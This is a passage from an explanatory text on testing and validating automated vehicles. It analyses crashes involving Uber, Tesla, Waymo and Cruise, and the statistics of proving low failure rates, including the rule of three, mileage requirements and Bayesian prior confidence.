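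Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not, which is a reasonable role for a safety driver in an experimental system. But the investigators cited research indicating that people are worse at noticing automation failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. A human monitor is therefore likely to be least dependable for the same rare failures that testing tends to miss.

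The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have provided another safeguard, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which commands would take priority, so both systems could run together.

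### Two simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated how its standard safety system would have responded across 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, with her moving in a straight line at a constant speed in each. Automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

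These results are evidence that Volvo's system could have braked in time, even if Herzberg had moved somewhat differently. But the simulation used ideal sensors, which detected her on a collision path from 50 metres away. It did not test whether real sensors would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night, and recognition was a central problem for Uber's system. This is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves on simulated and real inputs. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the stated limit for Volvo's pedestrian and cyclist protection.

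Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, filled part of the gap with a physical test. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together, the two exercises are good evidence that leaving Volvo's braking on would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. They do not justify claiming an 85% success rate for pedestrians in general, because Volvo chose its variations to cover uncertainty about one person's movement, not to match how often people cross in different ways.

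Uber tested recognition more directly by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, according to the NTSB. The new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when the car was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The old software had detected an object even earlier, so the new version's improvement was in recognising what the object was and where it was going.

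The recorded data is a realistic test only until the new software brakes. After that, the car's position would have differed from the recording, so Uber had to simulate the rest. But 4 seconds before impact there was still ample time to stop, so it is plausible that the new version would have prevented this crash. The new software also included other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained tracking history or the new crossing goal contributed.

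The test also used a case that the engineers already knew, so passing it shows only that they had fixed a known failure. The change to the tracking rule is general enough that it should help with other objects whose labels are unstable. To find out whether it would be enough for someone who stops halfway, turns back or pushes a wheelchair instead of a bicycle, Uber would have needed to test such variants without first using them to adjust the software.

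## What kinds of untested situation appear in other crashes?

The Tempe crash involved an ordinary hazard that Uber's design did not account for. Other crashes followed from an unfamiliar view of a familiar object, an odd arrangement of objects, a poor view of the road or a rare sequence of events. In each case, the developers may have been unable to foresee the situation, foreseen it but not tested for it, or known from tests or earlier crashes that the vehicle handled it badly. The vehicles had either driver assistance or an automated driving system.

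### Trucks crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The car was travelling at 74 mph in clear weather using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, which kept it in its lane and at a set speed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. The car's data contained no sign of braking, a collision warning or detection of any vehicle or object.

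The NTSB found that Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic braking to recognise slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane, which a camera normally views from behind, but not a truck crossing the car's path. This gap was more general than the one in Tesla's first public explanation, which was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. That explanation would make the crash an unlucky visual coincidence.

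Track tests support the general explanation. After the crash, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested a Tesla Model S and another manufacturer's car. The Tesla avoided a crash in most rear-end scenarios, but neither car responded effectively to a target vehicle that crossed its path or turned left across it.

NHTSA had known about this type of collision for years. In 2007 it began developing tests for automatic braking, and the project identified eight types of collision between vehicles. It could not demonstrate and validate tests for the two types closest to the Williston crash, which were straight crossing paths and left turns across a vehicle's path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the crash, and none indicated that its automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic. The industry had therefore foreseen the situation and left it out of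 the design. A test set of vehicles viewed from behind could have accurately measured how well the braking did what it was designed to do, but not how it would perform in a crash like Williston.

Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software did not enforce this. It classed the Williston highway, which has side roads crossing it, as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. If Tesla designs and tests a system for roads without cross traffic but lets drivers use it elsewhere, the test results do not apply to some of its actual use.

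NHTSA and the NTSB judged the crash differently. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's investigation, identified no defect, because the systems had performed as designed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, and that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods. Both can be right, since a system can meet a specification that omits a hazard drivers will encounter.

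On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot hit the side of a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph. As at Williston, the trailer sheared off the car's roof and the driver died. According to AP's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, Tesla told investigators that Autopilot's vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the collision warning and automatic braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic. The driver had turned on automatic steering about 10 seconds before impact, and Tesla said his hands had been off the wheel too briefly to trigger a warning.

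By then the gap was known, because a driver had died in almost the same way 34 months earlier and NHTSA had reproduced the failure on a track. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers had adequate safeguards.

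More training images of trailers from the side might have helped the vision system track the truck, but the automatic braking would not have responded to crossing traffic unless Tesla had also redesigned it to do so. Tesla could have avoided the need for either change by stopping drivers from using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

### Familiar objects in odd arrangements

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across part of a centre turn lane and part of a traffic lane. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and the damage was minor. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later, and in February 2024 it recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles.

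Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. A vehicle usually travels in the direction its wheels and body suggest, but a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it. A test that scored only whether the software detected the pickup could have missed this problem, as with Koopman's example of a worker holding a stop sign.

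The second collision shows that the error was systematic. If a temporary sensor fault had caused the first robotaxi to fail, another vehicle probably would not have failed in the same way within minutes. But both robotaxis met the same tow truck, so the two collisions provide very little evidence of how often such an arrangement occurs.

Waymo described the towing as improper, and this angle may be very rare. But towing is common, and an engineer listing the ways a vehicle can move in a direction it is not facing would probably include towing as well as skidding, so the general situation was foreseeable. It is unclear from Waymo's public account whether its tests before the crash omitted towed vehicles or included only ones towed in the normal way.

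On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb between it and the driveable part of the alley. In its recall of 672 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collision to its software, which had assigned the pole a low damage score and so underestimated the harm of hitting it, and to its map, which did not mark a hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo changed both the damage score and the map.

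Utility poles are common on streets, and most stand behind a kerb that would keep a car away from them. The software's low score for poles could go unnoticed as long as the kerb or the map prevented contact. Waymo could have found the error by testing the score without the kerb and the map boundary. Alleys with poles are easy to foresee, so Waymo probably had not tested this combination, although the recall does not rule out an earlier test that missed the error.

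Waymo's software had a gap that lasted longer. In May 2025 the company recalled software that had run on 1,212 vehicles because it could fail to avoid chains, gates and other thin or hanging barriers. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries. It had finished installing the corrected software by the end of 2024, before the recall.

Thin barriers are hard for sensors to detect, since a chain across a driveway returns few lidar points and takes up few pixels in an image. They are also a standard way to close a car park. Even if the first collision surprised Waymo, the hazard was known by the time of the later ones. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024, after reports that included collisions with gates and chains. Waymo may have made partial improvements, but for at least part of those two years it was operating vehicles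 with a known weakness. The low speeds and lack of injuries may explain why the company did not treat the repair as urgent. But if a vehicle pulled an equally thin chain tight at the height of a cyclist's neck, it could do much more harm than scratching its own paint.

### When the cameras have a poor view

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. It steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying only on cameras. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

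In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD responds to reduced visibility, based on four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, glare or airborne matter such as dust impaired the cameras, and the system either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

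NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the analysis covered 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common". Tesla had built a system to detect when its cameras lost their view, so it had foreseen that this could happen. It remains unclear how well Tesla had tested that system.

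In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the failsafe, and for the number of examples in each set that contained fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the counts of true and false positives and negatives and the threshold at which the failsafe triggers. The agency could use these numbers to distinguish between two explanations. If the test set contained very few foggy or dusty scenes, Tesla had little evidence that the failsafe worked in them. If it contained thousands and the failsafe missed many, Tesla had measured the problem and released the software anyway. Or the failsafe may have passed a large test whose scenes were easier than those in the crashes.

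NHTSA also asked Tesla what it had done to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it had given up to do so. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. A failsafe that triggers less often annoys fewer drivers but may miss more of the conditions it is meant to detect. The agency also asked why, in 2024, Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

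Tesla's repair appears to be partial. The fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The other six would have been unchanged. Tesla has also announced a method of processing camera data that it says eliminates the problem of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles.

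NHTSA asked Tesla to justify some of its public claims, including one that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. With that mileage, some Tesla has probably met almost any situation one could name, but a fleet can meet a situation often and still handle it badly, as Uber's cars did with jaywalkers. Tesla's fleet must have met glare and fog an enormous number of times, and these are the conditions under investigation.

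NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers until 23 September. The answer about the datasets was not one of them, so it was still due on 12 August. In early December 2026 the investigation appeared to be still open, with no sign of a recall.

### A rare sequence of events

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. The robotaxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, had been waiting at a traffic light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off while the woman was crossing against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the robotaxi and drove away.

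Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, published its reconstruction in January 2024. The robotaxi's errors followed from one another:

1. The system detected both the woman and the Nissan, but did not slow down for the collision that was about to happen beside it. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have recognised the danger and slowed or stopped.
2. After the Nissan hit the woman, the system no longer tracked her position accurately. It braked too late to lose much speed before hitting her.
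3. The system registered the impact, but the inaccurate track placed her beside the vehicle instead of in front of it. It therefore classified the crash as a side collision.
4. After a side collision of this kind, Cruise's software was designed to pull out of traffic. The vehicle had stopped, but it now moved off again with the woman underneath.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. A side camera had her lower legs in view, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track them as part of a person. The vehicle finally stopped because it registered an abnormality in its wheel speeds.

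Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The rule was dangerous here because it relied on the system's estimate of what it had hit and where, when that estimate was least reliable. Better tracking in step 2 might have prevented the dragging. Requiring the vehicle to stay still after any collision unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath might also have prevented it, and would work even when the tracking fails for some other reason.

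In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that they would remain stationary in such a case. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise could not have relied on ordinary test driving to reveal an event this rare, even with a fleet.

The hazard in this crash was foreseeable, although the sequence of events was arguably the hardest to predict of all these crashes. Few engineers would have written down in advance a sequence that included a second car, a pedestrian thrown sideways and a system that misidentified the type of collision. But Cruise had already planned for its vehicles to move after a collision, and a person trapped under a car is an obvious reason not to. Engineers could have asked what would happen if the system misjudged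 the impact, then tested the manoeuvre with a dummy under the vehicle, regardless of how a person might have ended up there. There is no public evidence that Cruise had tested for this hazard.

### Why crashes are a biased sample

None of these situations was clearly unforeseeable, which suggests that developers could find many dangerous gaps by analysing their designs and earlier incidents, though hindsight makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Once investigators have identified a trigger, it is easy to imagine an engineer listing it beforehand, along with thousands of other conditions that never caused a crash. Agencies also publish detailed reports on only a few crashes, and may prefer those with a clear lesson.

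A collection of crashes is an even worse guide to how common each kind of gap is. The number of crashes that a gap can be expected to cause is a product of three quantities:

expected crashes = encounters × probability of an error × probability that an error causes a crash.

Suppose a fleet meets one untested situation 100,000 times, makes an error in 1% of the encounters, and crashes after 1 in 1,000 of the errors. It meets another 100 times, makes an error every time, and crashes after 1 in 100 of the errors. The expected number of crashes is one in both cases, although the first situation produced 1,000 errors and the second 100. An investigator with one crash report for each could not tell which situation caused more errors. If errors in a third situation never led to a crash, there would be no crash report for it.

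Driver assistance makes the third quantity especially hard to judge. When a supervised Tesla fails to detect a truck and the driver brakes in time, the gap is the same as at Delray Beach, but the event does not enter the crash record. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports also requires companies to report many minor collisions involving automated driving systems, but only more serious ones involving driver assistance. This is one reason the public record includes a Waymo vehicle that touched a chain at low speed, while a similar scrape in a Tesla would probably be missing. The larger number of known Waymo incidents of this kind is therefore not evidence that Waymo's software handles thin barriers worse.

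Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes in poor visibility are therefore better read as a minimum.

To calculate crash rates, investigators also need exposure data, such as miles driven. The NTSB identified the lack of such data as a safety issue in its Williston report. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024. With these figures, investigators could calculate a rate for FSD crashes overall, but not for crashes in fog, because NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break down the miles by visibility.

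## How low a failure rate can a finite test demonstrate?

Developers have to show in advance that failures will be rare, and the best result they can hope for is a test with no failures. Such a test puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how many independent trials the developers ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore the value that solves

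(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that testers who apply the rule to many systems will set the limit below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below its limit. That probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

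If a detector makes no errors on 10,000 independent images, its error rate could be as high as 0.03%, or about 1 image in 3,300. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector with that error rate would make about 11 errors an hour. Most would be harmless, because the detector usually corrects the mistake on the next image, but the test alone cannot show which ones would matter.

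The limit is much weaker for a small group within the test set. In the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, 5 were pushing bicycles. A detector that finds all 5 could still miss up to 45% of such people, by the exact formula (3/*n* is too rough for so few trials). To show a recall of at least 99% for people pushing bicycles, a developer would need 299 of them and no misses. Low recall is also hard to demonstrate in a small group. Herd and colleagues' detector missed the only truck on a foggy night, so its measured recall was 0%, but one miss is compatible with any true recall up to 95%.

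When a test does produce failures, testers set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would give a 5% chance of that many failures or fewer. One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. For 10,000 images, the limits are 0.047% and 0.063%. A test with one failure can therefore support the same claim as a test with none, but it needs 58% more trials. Testers also have to decide on the number of trials beforehand. If they keep extending a test until the result looks good enough, the 5% error rate no longer holds.

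### From images to miles

The same calculation works for driving if each mile counts as a trial. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, used it to ask how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. They then made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding claims, all at 95% confidence:

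| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

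The second row is so much larger because estimating a failure rate requires observing failures. With *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

In the third row, the testers have to distinguish a rate of 1.09 from one of 0.872. The required distance grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a smaller improvement takes far more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. At these distances, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting a 20% improvement would be only 50%.

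A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail the test in the first row, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet that is 20% safer would have a 9% chance of none, and one that is ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

With 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph, the 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and the 8.8 billion miles 400 years. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before they put vehicles on the road in large numbers. Jones's arithmetic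 is correct but does not address that question, because a large fleet can collect the evidence only by exposing the public to the risk being measured.

### What robotaxi mileage shows about deaths

The death rate in human driving has changed little since Kalra and Paddock's calculation. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. A test fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death to demonstrate the 2025 rate, or 294 million to demonstrate the rate for the first half of 2026.

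Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it does not show that Waymo's vehicles cause no more deaths than human drivers. That figure applies only if nobody has died, and at least two people died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles in those areas during that period.

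The first death occurred in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo vehicle was stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a speeding SUV ran into them, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The crash involved six cars, killed one person and injured five. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) lists its vehicle's speed as 0 mph.

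The second death occurred in Tempe on 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo vehicle was turning right and had given way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to the company's account in *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (Boing Boing, 2025). According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025), the weather was clear and the street was within the system's operational design domain.

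A third death is not covered by the mileage count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the human rate. However, the upper limit is 6.3 divided by the mileage, or 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. The record is therefore compatible with a fleet much safer than human drivers and with one considerably worse.

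Other drivers appear to have caused both crashes. Leaving out the two deaths for that reason lowers Waymo's upper limit to 1.10 per 100 million miles, which equals the human rate for 2025. But the human rate includes people killed through someone else's fault, so a fair comparison would remove those deaths from the benchmark too. If that halved the benchmark, Waymo would need to drive about 545 million miles without causing a death for its upper limit to match.

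The national rate is an imperfect benchmark in other ways. It covers rural highways as well as the city streets where robotaxis mostly drive. It also counts each death once, against the miles driven by all vehicles. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo vehicles is harsher on Waymo, because it attributes every death in a six-car pile-up to Waymo even if only one of the cars was Waymo's.

As Waymo's fleet grows and logs more miles, some claims will become easier to demonstrate. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would still need more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed for an estimate within 20%. No similar calculation is possible for most competitors. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, they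 publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to.

Measuring the rate of a more frequent event takes less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo itself reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, with about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

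These results are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles avoid the common kinds of crash. We can reasonably expect fewer deaths as well, but only by assuming that a robotaxi's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's. That assumption is weakest in corner cases. Cruise's robotaxi made a collision worse by pulling over with a woman underneath, which a human driver would be unlikely to do, and a low crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

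### Why the real limit is weaker

The rule of three assumes independent trials, which consecutive frames from one drive are not. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. With *n* frames in drives of *m* frames each, and a correlation of *ρ* between the results on any two frames from the same drive, it is

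*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The denominator is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* because each frame shares its drive with *m* − 1 others, and each of those adds *ρ* times the frame's own variance. Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames from 200 drives of 500 frames, with a correlation of 0.1. The denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.1, or 50.9, so the effective sample size is about 1,965. If none of the frames produces an error, the upper limit is roughly 0.15%, instead of 0.003% for independent frames. The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for runs without failure, where the loss is still of this order.

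Recording more frames on the same drives barely increases the effective size. Ten times as many frames with the same correlation would raise it only to 1,996, and it could never pass 2,000. Spreading the original 100,000 frames over 2,000 drives of 50 frames would raise it to about 17,000. A developer also has to know the correlation between failures, but can't measure it directly from a test without failures. The best available substitute may be the detector's confidence values, which vary from frame to frame even when every detection is correct.

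Developers weaken the limit further when they reuse a test set. If they try 20 versions of a model and release one that makes no errors, they have had 20 chances of a lucky result. To keep the overall risk of a false claim at 5%, they can allow each version a risk of 0.25%, which raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. This correction works only if they chose the 20 versions without looking at the test results. If they study each failure, fix it and run the same test again, they will eventually reach zero errors on that test set whatever the error rate is on new images.

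Labelling errors limit how low a failure rate a test can demonstrate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled pedestrians and annotators overlooked another 240, the same proportion as for the clearer objects missing from KITTI's labels. A detector that finds all the labelled pedestrians has an apparent upper limit of 0.03% on its miss rate. If it missed the other 240, its true miss rate on these images would be 2.3%, almost 80 times that limit. A detector could well miss many of them, because whatever made a person hard for the annotators to notice may also make that person hard to detect.

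Finally, the limit applies only to the software that the developers tested. Waymo drove its 271 million miles with many versions, and it changed the software after the incidents with the towed pickup, the utility pole and the chains. If each release counted as a new system, a version that drove 50 million miles without a death would have an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Treating every release as new is too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. But an update can also introduce a fault, so the developers need a reason beyond the mileage to believe that the old record still applies.

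### What testing adds to prior confidence

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier and in a more extreme form. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with a single system would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving on US roads is one per 3.6 million hours, so the aviation target is about 275 times as strict.

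In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the need for so much testing. Predicting reliability from the rate at which developers find and fix faults would require extrapolating far beyond anything they had observed. Developers could also run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Two pedestrian detectors trained on similar data could well have the same weakness.

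Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related argument in the same year. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with probabilities based on earlier evidence and updates them after each new observation. As Strigini summarises it, the limited flying that an airliner does before certification adds almost nothing to the assessor's earlier confidence that it meets the billion-hour target. They also judged the other evidence for such claims too weak to make them plausible.

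Confidence grows slowly with failure-free driving. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after any period without a failure, the chance of another equally long period without one is 50%. Under that assumption, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would have a 50% chance of driving the next 275 million without one.

Few assessors start from complete ignorance, however. Strigini objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage, although no company would develop one without first taking many precautions. In work led by Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and his colleagues asked how much the driving adds to the confidence that these precautions justify. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor make a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*", instead of assigning a probability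 to every possible failure rate, which few people could do credibly. Here *ε* is an engineering goal stricter than the required rate *p*.

The method then fills in the rest as pessimistically as the statement allows. It puts the whole 90% at exactly *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 10% just above *p*, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. If *θ* is the prior confidence, the probability that the system meets the requirement after *n* miles without failure is at least

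*θ*e<sup>−*nε*</sup> / (*θ*e<sup>−*nε*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)e<sup>−*np*</sup>).

If the requirement is the 2025 human death rate and the goal is one tenth of it, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the goal is met needs about 75 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the requirement is met. The rule of three gives 272 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 297 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 519 million. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but a sceptical assessor may need more than the rule of three suggests. After a death, the assessor also has to state the lowest credible rate, because otherwise the most pessimistic reading of "no higher than *ε*" is a rate of zero, which a single death refutes.

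The result is only as reliable as the 90% prior. Strigini acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it. The prior must rest on evidence other than the miles in the calculation, because counting those miles twice would exaggerate their weight. Suitable evidence might include a thorough hazard analysis, track tests of the hazards it identified and safeguards that work when the main software fails. The assessor also needs some record of how often systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Strigini draws a comparison with new types of airliner. Most have had low accident rates, but a regulator has to judge whether a particular new type is one of the rare ones that kill many people before engineers find the design defects.

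Uber could not have justified a figure like 90% before the Tempe crash, because it had no formal safety plan and its design did not account for jaywalkers. A high score on a held-out test set with few corner cases would not have justified it either.

### The curse of rarity

Rare hazards are also hard to train for. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that safety-critical events are so rare, and can arise from so many combinations of conditions, that most driving data contains very little information about them. They consider this a more precise account than the usual "long tail", because the difficulty comes from how rare the events are, not from the shape of their distribution.

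In each step of training a neural network, the software uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that ordinary examples add only noise and the useful direction comes from the critical ones. They also assume that individual gradients are about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. Under these assumptions, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/*ρ*<sub>B</sub> times what it would be if the software ignored the ordinary examples, where *ρ*<sub>B</sub> is the share of critical ones. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

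The exact factor is only a rough guide, because the second assumption is, as Liu and Feng note, most plausible early in training, when the parameters are random. Later, a network usually gets ordinary examples right, and their gradients shrink. But the underlying difficulty does not depend on the theorem. If one example in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including one. Liu and Feng add that methods for unbalanced data generally handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1.

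Testing an automated driving system requires more driving as the system gets safer. When engineers fix a common failure, the remaining ones are rarer, so the fleet has to drive further to find the next example and further again to confirm that the fix worked. Halving a death rate doubles the distance needed to estimate it with the same relative precision.

The record since then suggests that the curse of rarity slows progress more than it prevents it. Liu and Feng (2022) judged in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, the longer first version of the argument, that automated vehicles were still more than ten times less safe than human drivers. They compared how often test drivers took over from the software with how often people crash, a poor comparison because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Four years later, the IIHS study found that Waymo's vehicles crashed much less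 often than human drivers, but it measured ordinary crashes, for which data is plentiful, while the argument is about rare ones.

Liu and Feng propose three remedies: training on more rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising, for example with roadside sensors. People learn to drive in less than 100 hours, so a model that reasoned as well as they do might need few examples of each hazard. Developers would still have to test whether it reasoned that well. Preventing dangerous situations makes a vehicle safer but leaves even fewer of them to learn from.

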